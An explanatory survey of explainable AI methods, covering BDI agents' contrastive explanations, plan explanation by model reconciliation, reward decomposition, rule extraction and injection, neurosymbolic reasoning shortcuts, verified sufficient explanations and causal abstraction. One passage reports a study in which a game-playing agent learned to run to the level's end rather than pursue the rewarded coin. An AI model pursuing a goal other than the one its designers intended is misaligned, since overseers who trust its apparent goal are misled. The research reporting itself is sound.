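People sometimes draw the wrong conclusions about what a robot believes. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a man or woman trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent of the viewers attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the human was deceiving it. Robots probably have no such beliefs, because they act mainly on information about the objects around them. The viewers who made this mistake were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. A robot that explains itself in terms of beliefs may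 therefore also have to make clear which beliefs it doesn't have.

### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, use the term "explainable agency" for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. They were thinking of a robot that receives its instructions, carries out a long mission with little or no contact, and afterwards answers a supervisor's questions. They list four abilities that such a robot needs:

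- It can explain how it made its plan, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each.
- It can report what it did, in more or less detail, and relate each action to its goals.
- It can explain where events departed from the plan, how it adapted, and what it would have done in other situations.
- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

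To do this, the robot has to keep a record of its options and choices as it works. MYCIN's history tree was a record of this kind for a single consultation. Langley and colleagues argue that a long mission is much harder to explain than a single recommendation. In 2017 they knew of no work that met all four requirements. They suggest judging an agent partly by whether people can predict its behaviour after hearing its explanations.

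Agent-based explanations describe an agent's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, but the agent doesn't have to use these internally. An explanation can therefore sound natural but misdescribe the program. BDI agents largely avoid this problem because their programmers write them in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

The BDI approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of human intentions and plans. A programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition for using it and a list of steps. When an event matches a plan's trigger and the agent's current beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent can adopt the plan as an intention. An explanation can be built from the same records that the program used to choose its action.

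### Why did you get your own card?

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues) presents a method for turning these records into explanations, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends it. The method uses a goal-plan tree, which shows how an agent's goals break down into smaller goals and finally into actions. For some goals the agent has to do everything on the next level down. For others it chooses one option, and each option can have a condition.

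In their running example, an agent at a university wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee from a machine that needs a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a better machine in her office, and a shop sells good but expensive coffee. The tree looks like this:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
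      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to the office, get a pod, make the coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It could have used a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was not in her office. Someone asks why it got its own card. The method finds the answer in four steps:

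1. Collect the goals above the action in the tree, leaving out any where the agent chose one option, because the chosen option is more informative. "Get a staff card" and "get coffee" drop out, leaving the desire for kitchen coffee.
2. Collect the beliefs that made the action possible. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available, which was the condition for kitchen coffee. If the question were about a later action, this step would also collect what the earlier actions required, except for anything the agent had brought about itself.
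3. At each choice, collect the failed conditions that ruled out other options. Ann was not in her office.
4. At each choice, record a preference for the chosen option over any other that was available. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The answer therefore has six factors: one desire, three beliefs and two preferences.

The preferences are the least certain part of this answer. Step 4 infers them from the choice itself, so a listener who hears "I preferred my own card" may learn only that the agent took it. If a program tries its options in a fixed order, calling the result a preference would be misleading. Winikoff therefore labels such choices separately and explains them by listing the earlier options whose conditions failed, without mentioning preferences.

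The original method could also explain the agent's preferences. Programmers labelled each source of coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and ranked these attributes by importance. The agent could then explain that it went to the shop because the coffee there was the best and quality mattered most. It could also report that it had tried to get office coffee and failed, for example because Ann had left for a meeting before the agent arrived.

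Listeners seem to want explanations that include the agent's preferences, but with more detail than a general statement of them. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations, and two ranked above the rest. One combined a preference with beliefs, for example that this was the best coffee available and that the agent had no money. The other made a specific comparison, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In two of the three situations tested, the lowest-ranked explanation gave only the general preference, that this was the best coffee available.

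A goal by itself can be just as uninformative. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) surveyed 33 people about a household robot. In one example, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it first goes to open the dishwasher because it can't do so with its hands full. Across the scenarios, people rated the usefulness of explanations that gave only the overall goal at 1.59 out of 5, explanations that gave the key circumstances at 4.38, and long lists of the robot's beliefs at 3.88. The low score for goals makes sense because users who have just given the robot a task already know its goal, and need the belief that connects it to the odd action.

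### Instead of a colleague's card?

Six factors make a long answer to a question about a card. People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative action in mind, and Winikoff uses that alternative to shorten the answer. The method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate, and removes most of what the paths share. It also drops the requirements of earlier actions, assuming that anyone surprised by those would have asked about them first.

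Suppose someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's. The paths to the two cards separate at "get a staff card", so the desire for kitchen coffee, Ann's absence and the price of shop coffee apply equally to both.

| Factor in the full explanation | Where it comes from | Kept in the contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No |
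| Had its own card | Requirement of the action | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Condition for kitchen coffee | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Failed condition for office coffee | No |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Choice of card | Yes |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Choice of coffee | No |

The answer is now that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

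How much this shortens the explanation depends on the alternative. If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's definitions keep all six factors, including the preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the listener doesn't name an alternative, the method combines the answers for every alternative it counts as possible, which here again gives all six.

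Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five branches below every goal. For every action in a tree, the software generated a run in which the agent took that action, then counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each possible alternative. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became. The difference grows because a full explanation accumulates reasons from earlier actions and from choices higher in the tree, many of which a contrastive explanation can leave out.

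Winikoff chose the size of the random trees to resemble an existing 22-node tree for making pancakes. He also found that the answers were much shorter on two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for logistics. The test shows that the answers are shorter, but not that they contain what a listener wants to know. People in Winikoff's later study did not always prefer the shorter answers.

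### Explaining by correcting the listener

A list of the agent's reasons does little to help someone who misunderstands the task. Researchers in explainable planning study this problem. A planner is a program that uses a model of the task to search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The model specifies the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier explanations of plans as a "soliloquy", because the system explained its plan only in terms of its own model. They argue that the best possible plan needs no explanation for someone who has the same model as the system and can plan equally well. If a good plan puzzles an observer, the observer's model probably differs from the system's, and the explanation should correct the observer's model.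 They call this model reconciliation.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Fetch has to move a block from one place to another. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. An observer who doesn't know about the risk expects three actions and wonders why there are four. The observer's model lacks three facts:

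- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The first fact is enough to explain the plan. An observer who knows that Fetch can't drive with its arm out can see that the four-action plan is the shortest one that works.

Let π be the robot's plan, C(π, M) its cost in a model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If every action costs 1, then in the observer's original model C(π, M) = 4 and C*(M) = 3. A complete explanation changes the observer's model into a model M′ in which C(π, M′) = C*(M′). In this example, both costs are 4. The smallest set of changes that makes the two costs equal is a minimally complete explanation.

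A minimal explanation can stop working when the observer learns more. Suppose the observer has heard that driving requires a tucked arm, and later finds out that it also requires a lowered torso. An observer who doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso would now think the plan was missing a step. If Fetch explains at the start that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso, the plan still makes sense if the observer later learns that the torso must be lowered. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the robot's model and the observer's can undo it. Monotonic explanations are usually longer, but they suit people who work with the same robot for months.

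The software finds an explanation by trying changes to the observer's model one at a time. It considers only changes that agree with the robot's own model, which may itself be wrong. If the hospital robot has mistaken sunlight for a bed, it will wrongly tell the nurse that there is a bed in the corridor.

This approach also requires the robot to have a model of the listener's beliefs, in the same format as its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has one, but in practice the robot would have to learn what the nurse believes about the building and could easily get this wrong.

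Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran a further study with students to see whether people explain plans in a similar way. The students played a robot in a damaged building and had to explain its route to a teammate with an out-of-date map. Twelve students only had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce minimal explanations, but these students generally did so only when told to be brief. The maps didn't differ much, so listing every difference took little effort. Many students also added written comments, which suggests that they didn't think corrections to the map were enough.

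A plan can have several minimal explanations of the same length. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some of these more than others, although the theory treats them as equivalent.

A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) says that an agent with a model of a person's expectations can either behave as the person expects or communicate to change those expectations. The hospital robot could take the corridor the nurse expects if the delay were small, but Fetch can't drive with its arm out, so it would have to explain.

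Another approach, presented by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), turns a listener's question, such as "why not take the short corridor?", into a new requirement and has the planner solve the task again. The nurse can then compare the two plans and see, for example, that the short corridor would make the delivery four minutes late. This method doesn't need a model of what she believes, but she has to know which alternative to ask about.

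### What the reviews found

Much of this research was still preliminary when Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed it in 2019. Of the 62 papers they covered, from 2008 to 2018, 32% contained no evaluation, 59% reported a study with users, mostly in fairly simple scenarios, and 9% tested only the algorithm. The reviewers describe "a considerable portion" of the papers as conceptual, lacking evaluation or dealing with simple scenarios, but they don't count the conceptual papers separately. They rated the reporting of results as good in only 12 papers and poor in 27.

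The review also weakens the claim that this tradition builds on how people explain things, since 39 of the 62 papers relied on no theory from psychology or social science. Twenty-two papers did not state how their system generated explanations. BDI was the most common established design, but only nine papers used it.

Almost all the papers dealt with agents explaining themselves to people, and very few with agents explaining themselves to each other. Explanations between agents could matter in a hospital where several robots share a lift, because a robot that learns why another has stopped can decide whether to wait. A robot could also use a more technical explanation than a nurse would want, so methods designed around human psychology may not suit it.

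In a later review, *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) cover ground that the earlier one left out, concentrating on agents that use machine learning. They note that researchers in explainable planning distance themselves from machine learning, and describe learned systems as still far from explainable. They also separate transparency, where a readable explanation matches how the agent decided, from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is right but need not describe how the agent made it.

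Another limitation is the assumption that the system knows more than the person does. Zahedi and Kambhampati's survey lists 23 works in which an AI system helps a person, and all of them make this assumption. Model reconciliation also makes it when it treats the robot's model as the correct one. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person might instead get the robot to change its model, but their method only covers corrections to the person's model, so a nurse who can see that the corridor is empty could not use it to correct the robot.

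The kind of agent studied has also changed. Thellman and de Graaf report that research on explaining robots now mostly uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Of the papers in the 2019 review, only three used neural networks, and six used the mathematical decision models that usually underlie reinforcement learning.

### Agents that learned their behaviour

This change leads to the main objection to Winikoff's method. The method relies on desires and beliefs that a programmer wrote into the agent, with names and conditions. An agent trained by trial and error has a policy, often a neural network, that determines its action in each situation. It has no goal-plan tree, and its policy has no entry for a desire such as "wanted kitchen coffee".

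An agent's goal can differ from the reward its designers wrote down, as Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. An explanation based on the reward would have been that the agent wanted the coin, and nothing in its behaviour during training would have contradicted this.

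One reply is to look at what the agent has learned to expect. Many of these agents estimate the total future reward for each possible action and choose the action with the highest estimate. In 2019 Zoe Juozapaitis, Anurag Koul and colleagues proposed splitting the reward into meaningful parts and training the agent to estimate each part separately. Suppose the designers of a hospital robot give it separate rewards for punctuality, avoiding collisions and saving energy. At the junction, its estimates might be:

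| | Punctuality | Collisions | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Short corridor | 8 | −5 | −1 | 2 |
| Difference | −2 | +4 | −1 | +1 |

The robot takes the long corridor because that route's advantage in avoiding collisions (4) outweighs its disadvantages in punctuality and energy (3). This is close to one of Winikoff's preferences, but it is based on numbers that determined the choice. The explanation does not cover why the robot expects more collisions in the short corridor, which could be because of a bed or a patch of sunlight. Designers also have to split the reward before training, and the explanation can only mention the parts they chose.

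Other researchers explain an agent's behaviour as a whole. In 2018 Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, which selects short clips of an agent at the moments when its choice matters most. It measures importance as the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimates for the available actions. The difference is only 1 at the junction above but 53 at the top of a staircase, where one action has an estimate of 3 and another −50, so the summary would show the staircase. A safety officer could use such clips to decide where to let the robot work, but the clips don't explain why it acts as it does.

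Researchers can also ascribe goals to an agent by watching it, as people do with one another. Winikoff suggests using policy graphs to apply the contrastive method to agents without explicit goals. To make one, researchers describe each situation with a few readable facts, such as "at the junction" or "something in the short corridor". They then count how often the agent takes each action in each situation and record what happens next. If the robot nearly always takes the long corridor when something is in the short one, and then nearly always reaches the laboratory, they can ascribe to it the intention of getting there. Victor Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues used such graphs in 2024 to answer "why?" questions about opaque agents.

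A policy graph needs no access to the agent's network, but like other explanations based only on behaviour, it can attribute the wrong goal to the agent. The agent in the coin game would have seemed to intend to reach the coin until somebody moved it. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the agent in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. They disagree separately about whether real beliefs can be found inside a trained network.

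Thellman and de Graaf doubt that agents based on reinforcement learning can correct people who credit them with beliefs about other people's beliefs. Their main evidence is that a different type of learning model did better than reinforcement learning in research that modelled how young children learn to reason about beliefs. That is a weak reason to expect robots to fail, because the part of a robot that explains its actions doesn't have to learn in the same way as the part that chooses them.

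The need for someone to supply the vocabulary is harder to avoid. The hospital robot's designers chose "punctuality" and "collisions" as parts of its reward, and whoever makes its policy graph has to decide which facts to record. If nobody records where the sun falls on the floor, the graph can't show that the robot turns away from sunlight.

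## Combining symbolic and sub-symbolic explanation

A neural network can learn to recognise a bed, while a rule-based program has reasoning that people can read. Researchers who want both have to connect the network's numbers to statements that a person can understand, and they have four main ways of doing it:

| | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| **Extraction** | A trained network | Rules or a decision tree that imitate it |
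| **Injection and neurosymbolic design** | Training data and written rules | A system that learned under the rules or reasons with them |
| **Logic-based explanation** | A trained model and one input | A small set of input values that guarantees the output |
| **Causal abstraction** | A trained network and a readable algorithm | A score for how well the algorithm describes the network's internal steps |

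The difficulty in each case is making sure that the readable part matches what the network does.

### Extracting rules from a network

Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed 132 extraction methods. Nearly half treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs. An engineer who wanted a decision tree would proceed roughly as follows:

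1. Collect inputs, and make up more where real ones are scarce.
2. Run the network on each input and record its output, whether or not that output is correct.
3. Grow a tree that predicts these outputs, choosing at each point the yes-no question that separates them best.
4. Measure the tree's fidelity on inputs that played no part in growing it.

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree that approximates a trained neural network. Few real examples remain deep in the tree to choose the next question, so TREPAN generates new ones and uses the network's outputs to label them.

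The other methods use the model's internal numbers. Suppose a neuron in a bank's loan model adds 4 for each of three warning signs (a missed payment, high debt and a recent job loss), subtracts 6, and becomes active if the result is above zero. One sign gives −2 and two give 2, so the neuron follows the rule "at least two of these three". Real weights are rarely this uniform, so Geoffrey Towell and Shavlik's method from the early 1990s groups similar weights and replaces each group with its average, which can make the rule somewhat less faithful to the model. The "at least" form keeps rules short, since expressing "at least five of these ten" with only "and" and "or" would take 252 combinations.

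Methods that use a model's weights have more information, but each one suits only a particular type of model. Black-box methods can in principle work on any classifier.

Fidelity is a weak guide to the extracted tree's accuracy. Suppose the hospital robot's network labels 900 of 1,000 corridor photographs correctly, and a tree with 94% fidelity disagrees with it on 60. There are only two labels, "clear" and "obstructed", so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the network is right in all 60 cases, the tree is right on 900 − 60 = 840 photographs. If the network is wrong in all 60, the tree is right on 900 + 60 = 960. The tree's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

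A tree with 96% accuracy has failed to reproduce 60 of the network's 100 mistakes, so the higher figure isn't necessarily better for an engineer who needs to see those mistakes to find faults. Average fidelity also doesn't show where the tree and the network differ. If 60 of a bank's 1,000 applicants are over 75, a tree could differ from the model on all of them and still have 94% fidelity.

A larger tree can disagree with the network less often, but a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano find in *Symbols and Neurons* that compact rules often imitate a network well on tables of data, such as loan records. On images, the rules either become too numerous to read or cover only a small part of the network's behaviour. Image rules can also lack meaningful terms. A rule about loans can refer to "income" and "debt", but a rule about the brightness of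 pixel 4,071 explains nothing to a nurse. Most of the methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed were designed for tables.

Extracted rules go out of date when engineers retrain the network or its inputs change. A decision tree fitted to summer photographs may match the network's outputs poorly in winter light, so someone has to keep measuring how closely the two agree.

Few people seem to use these methods routinely, judging by the available software. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable programs for only 27 of the 132 methods, and 10 of those were reusable libraries. Most of the methods date from the 1990s to the 2010s, when rule extraction was already the isolated specialty shown in the citation maps.

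Ciatto and colleagues suggest using rule extraction to debug networks. An analyst might extract the rules from a loan model, discover that it refuses everyone under 25, correct that rule and retrain the network with the corrected rules. The last step requires a way to put rules into a network.

### Adding rules to the training

Injection methods make a network use written knowledge, such as rules. Ciatto and colleagues reviewed 117 of them and distinguished three strategies. Engineers can build part of the network to mirror the rules, with neurons for statements and connections for "and" and "or". They can convert the knowledge into lists of numbers and supply these to the network as extra input. Or they can penalise the network during training when its outputs break a rule.

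Stan and colleagues write the penalty method in a general form. Training normally adjusts the network's weights θ to make a loss L(θ), which measures its errors on labelled examples, as small as possible. With injected rules C, it minimises

L(θ) + λ L_sym(θ; C)

where L_sym measures how badly the outputs violate the rules, and λ sets how much a violation counts compared with an ordinary error.

One choice for L_sym is the semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. Suppose the robot's network gives separate scores for "clear" and "obstructed", and the rule is that exactly one of the two descriptions is true. For an unlabelled photograph, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6. If they are treated as independent probabilities, the chance that exactly one description is true is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6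 = 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. If training moves the scores to 0.95 and 0.1, the chance rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to about 0.15.

This lets the network learn from photographs without labels, which are much cheaper to collect. But the reversed scores, 0.1 and 0.95, have the same low penalty. The rule trains the network to favour one answer strongly, but the network still needs some labelled photographs to learn which answer is correct.

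A penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the rule. Stan and colleagues warn that developers can claim a property holds "by construction" only if they enforce it strictly, for example by preventing the system from producing any output that breaks the rule. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, makes violations rarer but makes the network less accurate if the rule is incomplete or wrong.

Most methods for injecting symbolic knowledge into a neural network accept only simple logic or graphs of facts. They have trouble with a recursive definition such as "a ward connects to the laboratory if it has a corridor to the laboratory or to another ward that connects to it". Applying such a definition may take any number of steps, but a standard network passes information forward through a fixed number of layers.

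Other rules can be bypassed. A bank can bar the use of postcodes in its model, but Stan and colleagues note that the model may be able to reconstruct them from property values or the types of local business.

Injection is a limited form of explanation even when it works. Ciatto and colleagues describe it as a way to bypass the need for transparency, since people can rely on the network to respect rules they already trust. A nurse may know that the robot never reports a corridor as both clear and obstructed, but still not know why it reported a particular corridor as obstructed.

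### Building logic into the system

A neurosymbolic system can use readable statements to produce its output. DeepProbLog, a well-known example that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines neural networks with a logic program whose facts have probabilities.

In the standard demonstration, the system receives images of two handwritten digits and outputs their sum. A network estimates which digit each image shows, and a logic program adds them. Training provides only the correct sum, so the network has to learn to recognize the digits without labels for them.

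Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, so the correct sum is 3. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2, and the second image 0.3 of being a 1 and 0.7 of being a 2. Two combinations add up to 3, so the probability of the correct sum is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Training adjusts the network's weights to increase this number. Afterwards, the system can explain its answer by reporting that the first digit is a 1, the second is a 2, and 1 + 2 = 3. These statements are part of how the system reached the answer, so explaining it doesn't require fitting a second model to imitate the system.

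Stan and colleagues describe several other arrangements. Some systems pass part of the problem to a separate symbolic program, as the language-model agent LLM+P does with its planner. Others convert rules into layers of the network, so that a user can see which rules were active. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then bases its output only on those predictions. If the model wrongly reports a bone spur in an X-ray, a doctor can correct that concept and see how the diagnosis changes.

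These systems can explain their outputs only in terms of the concepts their designers chose, and someone usually has to label training examples for each concept. The named concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. For example, if a model reports "bone spur" as a score rather than a yes or no, small differences in the score can pass information about something else in the image to the next stage.

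Adding logic often makes a system slower or harder to train, but not necessarily less accurate. Stan and colleagues report that systems with added logic often match ordinary networks on artificial reasoning tasks, though some lose a few points of accuracy on real-world data.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

In the DeepProbLog example, the sum of the two digits would have been just as probable if the network had its probabilities the wrong way round. If it gave the first image a probability of 0.2 of being a 1 and 0.8 of being a 2, and the second image 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of the sum would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7, which is also 0.62. The training therefore can't distinguish a network that recognises the digits from one that swaps them.

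This is a reasoning shortcut. The system gets the right answers using concepts that don't match their labels. Its explanation for the sum above might be that the first digit is a 2, the second is a 1, and 2 + 1 = 3. The arithmetic is correct and the explanation accurately describes what the program did, but the program misidentified both digits.

Suppose the training data contain only the digits 0 to 3, always in the pairs 1 and 2 or 0 and 3, so the correct sum is always 3. The network can read each pair in four ways that add up to 3 (0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0). That makes 16 ways to read the four digits with a perfect score in training, and 15 of them are wrong. The mistake appears when the system adds a new pair. If it swaps 1 and 2, it will add an image of a 1 to an image of a 3 and get 5 instead of 4.

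More varied examples help. If the engineers add the pair 0 and 1, with the sum 1, only the correct reading and one other still fit. The other swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so it misreads every digit but gets every training sum right. Adding a pair of 1s, with the sum 2, rules it out.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) formalises this problem as a search for every reading that satisfies the training constraints. It shows that ruling out swaps between two concepts isn't enough, because three or more can still exchange meanings in a cycle. It also proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Engineers can fully check a small task like the one above, but may not be able to do so for one with hundreds of concepts.

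*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses a driving system to introduce the problem. A car has to stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a network that confuses the two will still stop every time. The confusion becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The paper argues that many tasks don't provide enough information for a system to learn the right concepts, and warns that people are likely to take the concepts' names at face value.

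In another type of shortcut, the network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never reports a bed will never break the rule "if there is a bed, the corridor is obstructed". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that this is a particular risk when labels are few and the rules provide most of the training signal. It proposes a form of logic programming that works with gradient-based training as a remedy for both types of shortcut.

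The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows that a few labels can be enough if the system stores the labelled examples as prototypes and recognises a concept by an input's similarity to them. With one labelled example per concept, this method raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for recognising the concepts from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits, and from 25% to 94% on a logic puzzle. F1 combines the share of the system's reports of a concept that are correct with the share of the concept's instances that the system finds. The theoretical argument for the method assumes that examples of the same concept form a cluster in the network's activations. Clean images of digits probably fit this assumption better than photographs of hospital corridors, although the method also improved concept learning on a driving dataset.

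If labels aren't available, a system can at least indicate which of its concepts are uncertain. In 2024, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues proposed training several versions of a network in a way that favors different interpretations. If all the versions fit the training data but disagree about whether an image shows a 1 or a 2, the system reports low confidence in that digit.

### Input values that guarantee a prediction

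Logic-based methods explain a trained model without copying it or changing how it is trained. To explain one prediction, they look for a set of input values that guarantees it whatever the other inputs are. The set is minimal if removing any value would break the guarantee.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and low debt, or if the applicant has a guarantor:

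approve = (high income AND low debt) OR guarantor

Maria has a high income, low debt and a guarantor, and the model approves her loan. Having a guarantor is enough for approval, so {guarantor} is a minimal sufficient explanation. Her high income and low debt are also enough together, but neither is enough alone, so {high income, low debt} is another. Only {guarantor} also has the fewest possible features. The set {high income, guarantor} is sufficient but not minimal, because her income isn't needed.

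Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give the formal definition. Let f be the model, x the input, Ω(x) the set of alternative inputs under consideration and 𝒳 a set of features. Then 𝒳 is sufficient if

for every x′ in Ω(x): if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in 𝒳, then f(x′) = f(x)

For Maria, Ω contains all eight combinations of the three facts. For an image, it usually contains only small changes, such as making any pixel up to 5% brighter or darker. The guarantee then covers only those changes, so an engineer couldn't use it to predict what the network would do if somebody moved the bed.

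The simplest way to find a minimal set is to start with all the values fixed and try to free them one at a time. For each one, a program called a verifier searches for an alternative input that would change the result. If there is none, the value stays free. For Maria, the steps might be:

1. Free her income. Her guarantor still guarantees approval, so it stays free.
2. Free her debt. The guarantor is still enough, so it stays free too.
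3. Free the guarantor. The model would now refuse an applicant with a low income and no guarantor, so this value has to be fixed again.

The result is {guarantor}. If the program had freed the guarantor first, it would have ended with {high income, low debt}. The order therefore affects the explanation's content and length. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

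Checking features one at a time is also slow. A small 32-by-32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, so the verifier may have to run 1,024 times, and a single run can take very long on a large network. Checking each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsafe, because each of Maria's three facts is unnecessary when the other two are fixed, but freeing all three would remove the guarantee.

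*FAME* speeds up the search by freeing whole groups of features. It calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could help a rival label. Suppose "obstructed" leads "clear" by at least 10 points when nothing changes, and three regions of a photograph could reduce this lead by at most 3, 4 and 2. Together they could reduce it by at most 9, so the program can safely free all three. Adding a fourth region that could reduce it by 5 would bring the total to 14, and the guarantee would fail. The true combined effect may be smaller than the sum of these limits, so the method can keep features that aren't needed. Boumazouza and colleagues use a second stage to remove them and to measure how far the first result was from a minimal one.

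*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a much smaller network and refines it until the explanation is minimal, while ensuring that each guarantee also holds for the original network. Guarantees about a stand-in model don't always carry over in this way. For example, a sufficient set is easy to find for an extracted decision tree, but it may not guarantee anything about the network that the tree imitates.

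Recent methods can handle networks of a useful size. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of their cautious type for a ResNet, a common image classifier design, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. De Palma and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, produced meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear activations. They changed the definition of an explanation to allow for verifiers that can't always find a proof, even when the guarantee holds. Language models are still far too large for these methods. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 4.7 million neurons with non-linear activations and uses all of them for every token.

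A proven guarantee is more useful than a heat map, which guarantees nothing, to someone who has to certify a safety-critical product. But the explanation is only as readable as the inputs it lists. Maria understands "guarantor", but nobody can interpret a list of 300 pixels without marking them on the photograph.

### Testing a readable algorithm by swapping values

In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm as a guess about how a network works, then tests whether the network's internal steps correspond to it. The researcher copies activations from one run into another, as in activation patching, but the algorithm also has to predict the new output.

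Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The researcher also has a guess about which group of activations holds the intermediate sum. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The algorithm's intermediate sum is 3 and its answer is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 9. The intermediate sum is now 9.
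3. In the algorithm, put the 9 into the first calculation in place of the 3. The answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
4. In the network, repeat the first run, but replace the chosen group of activations with its values from the second run. Check whether the network now gives 12.

If it does, the test supports the guess. Other answers suggest different explanations. An answer of 6 means that replacing those activations had no effect. An answer of 15, which is 1 + 14, would suggest that the network added the last two numbers first and that the activations hold that sum. An answer of 18, the total from the second run, would suggest that the activations already contain the whole result.

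The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network and the algorithm agree. Unlike an extracted tree's fidelity, this score covers what happens inside the network as well as its final output.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the method in 2021 to language models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an early language model from Google, matched parts of a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network showed no such structure. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues studied how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, judges whether a price falls between two limits. They found that it closely follows an algorithm that checks the price against each limit separately and then combines the two results. Both tasks are simple, and the researchers had a plausible algorithm for each before they started,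 whereas nobody has one for how a model writes a letter.

A value like the intermediate sum may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mathematical transformation to find it. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can make almost any network match any algorithm. In one experiment, their transformations perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. A close match is therefore meaningful only if the transformation is simple. Most researchers limit it to linear combinations of activations, but they haven't proved that networks store information this way.

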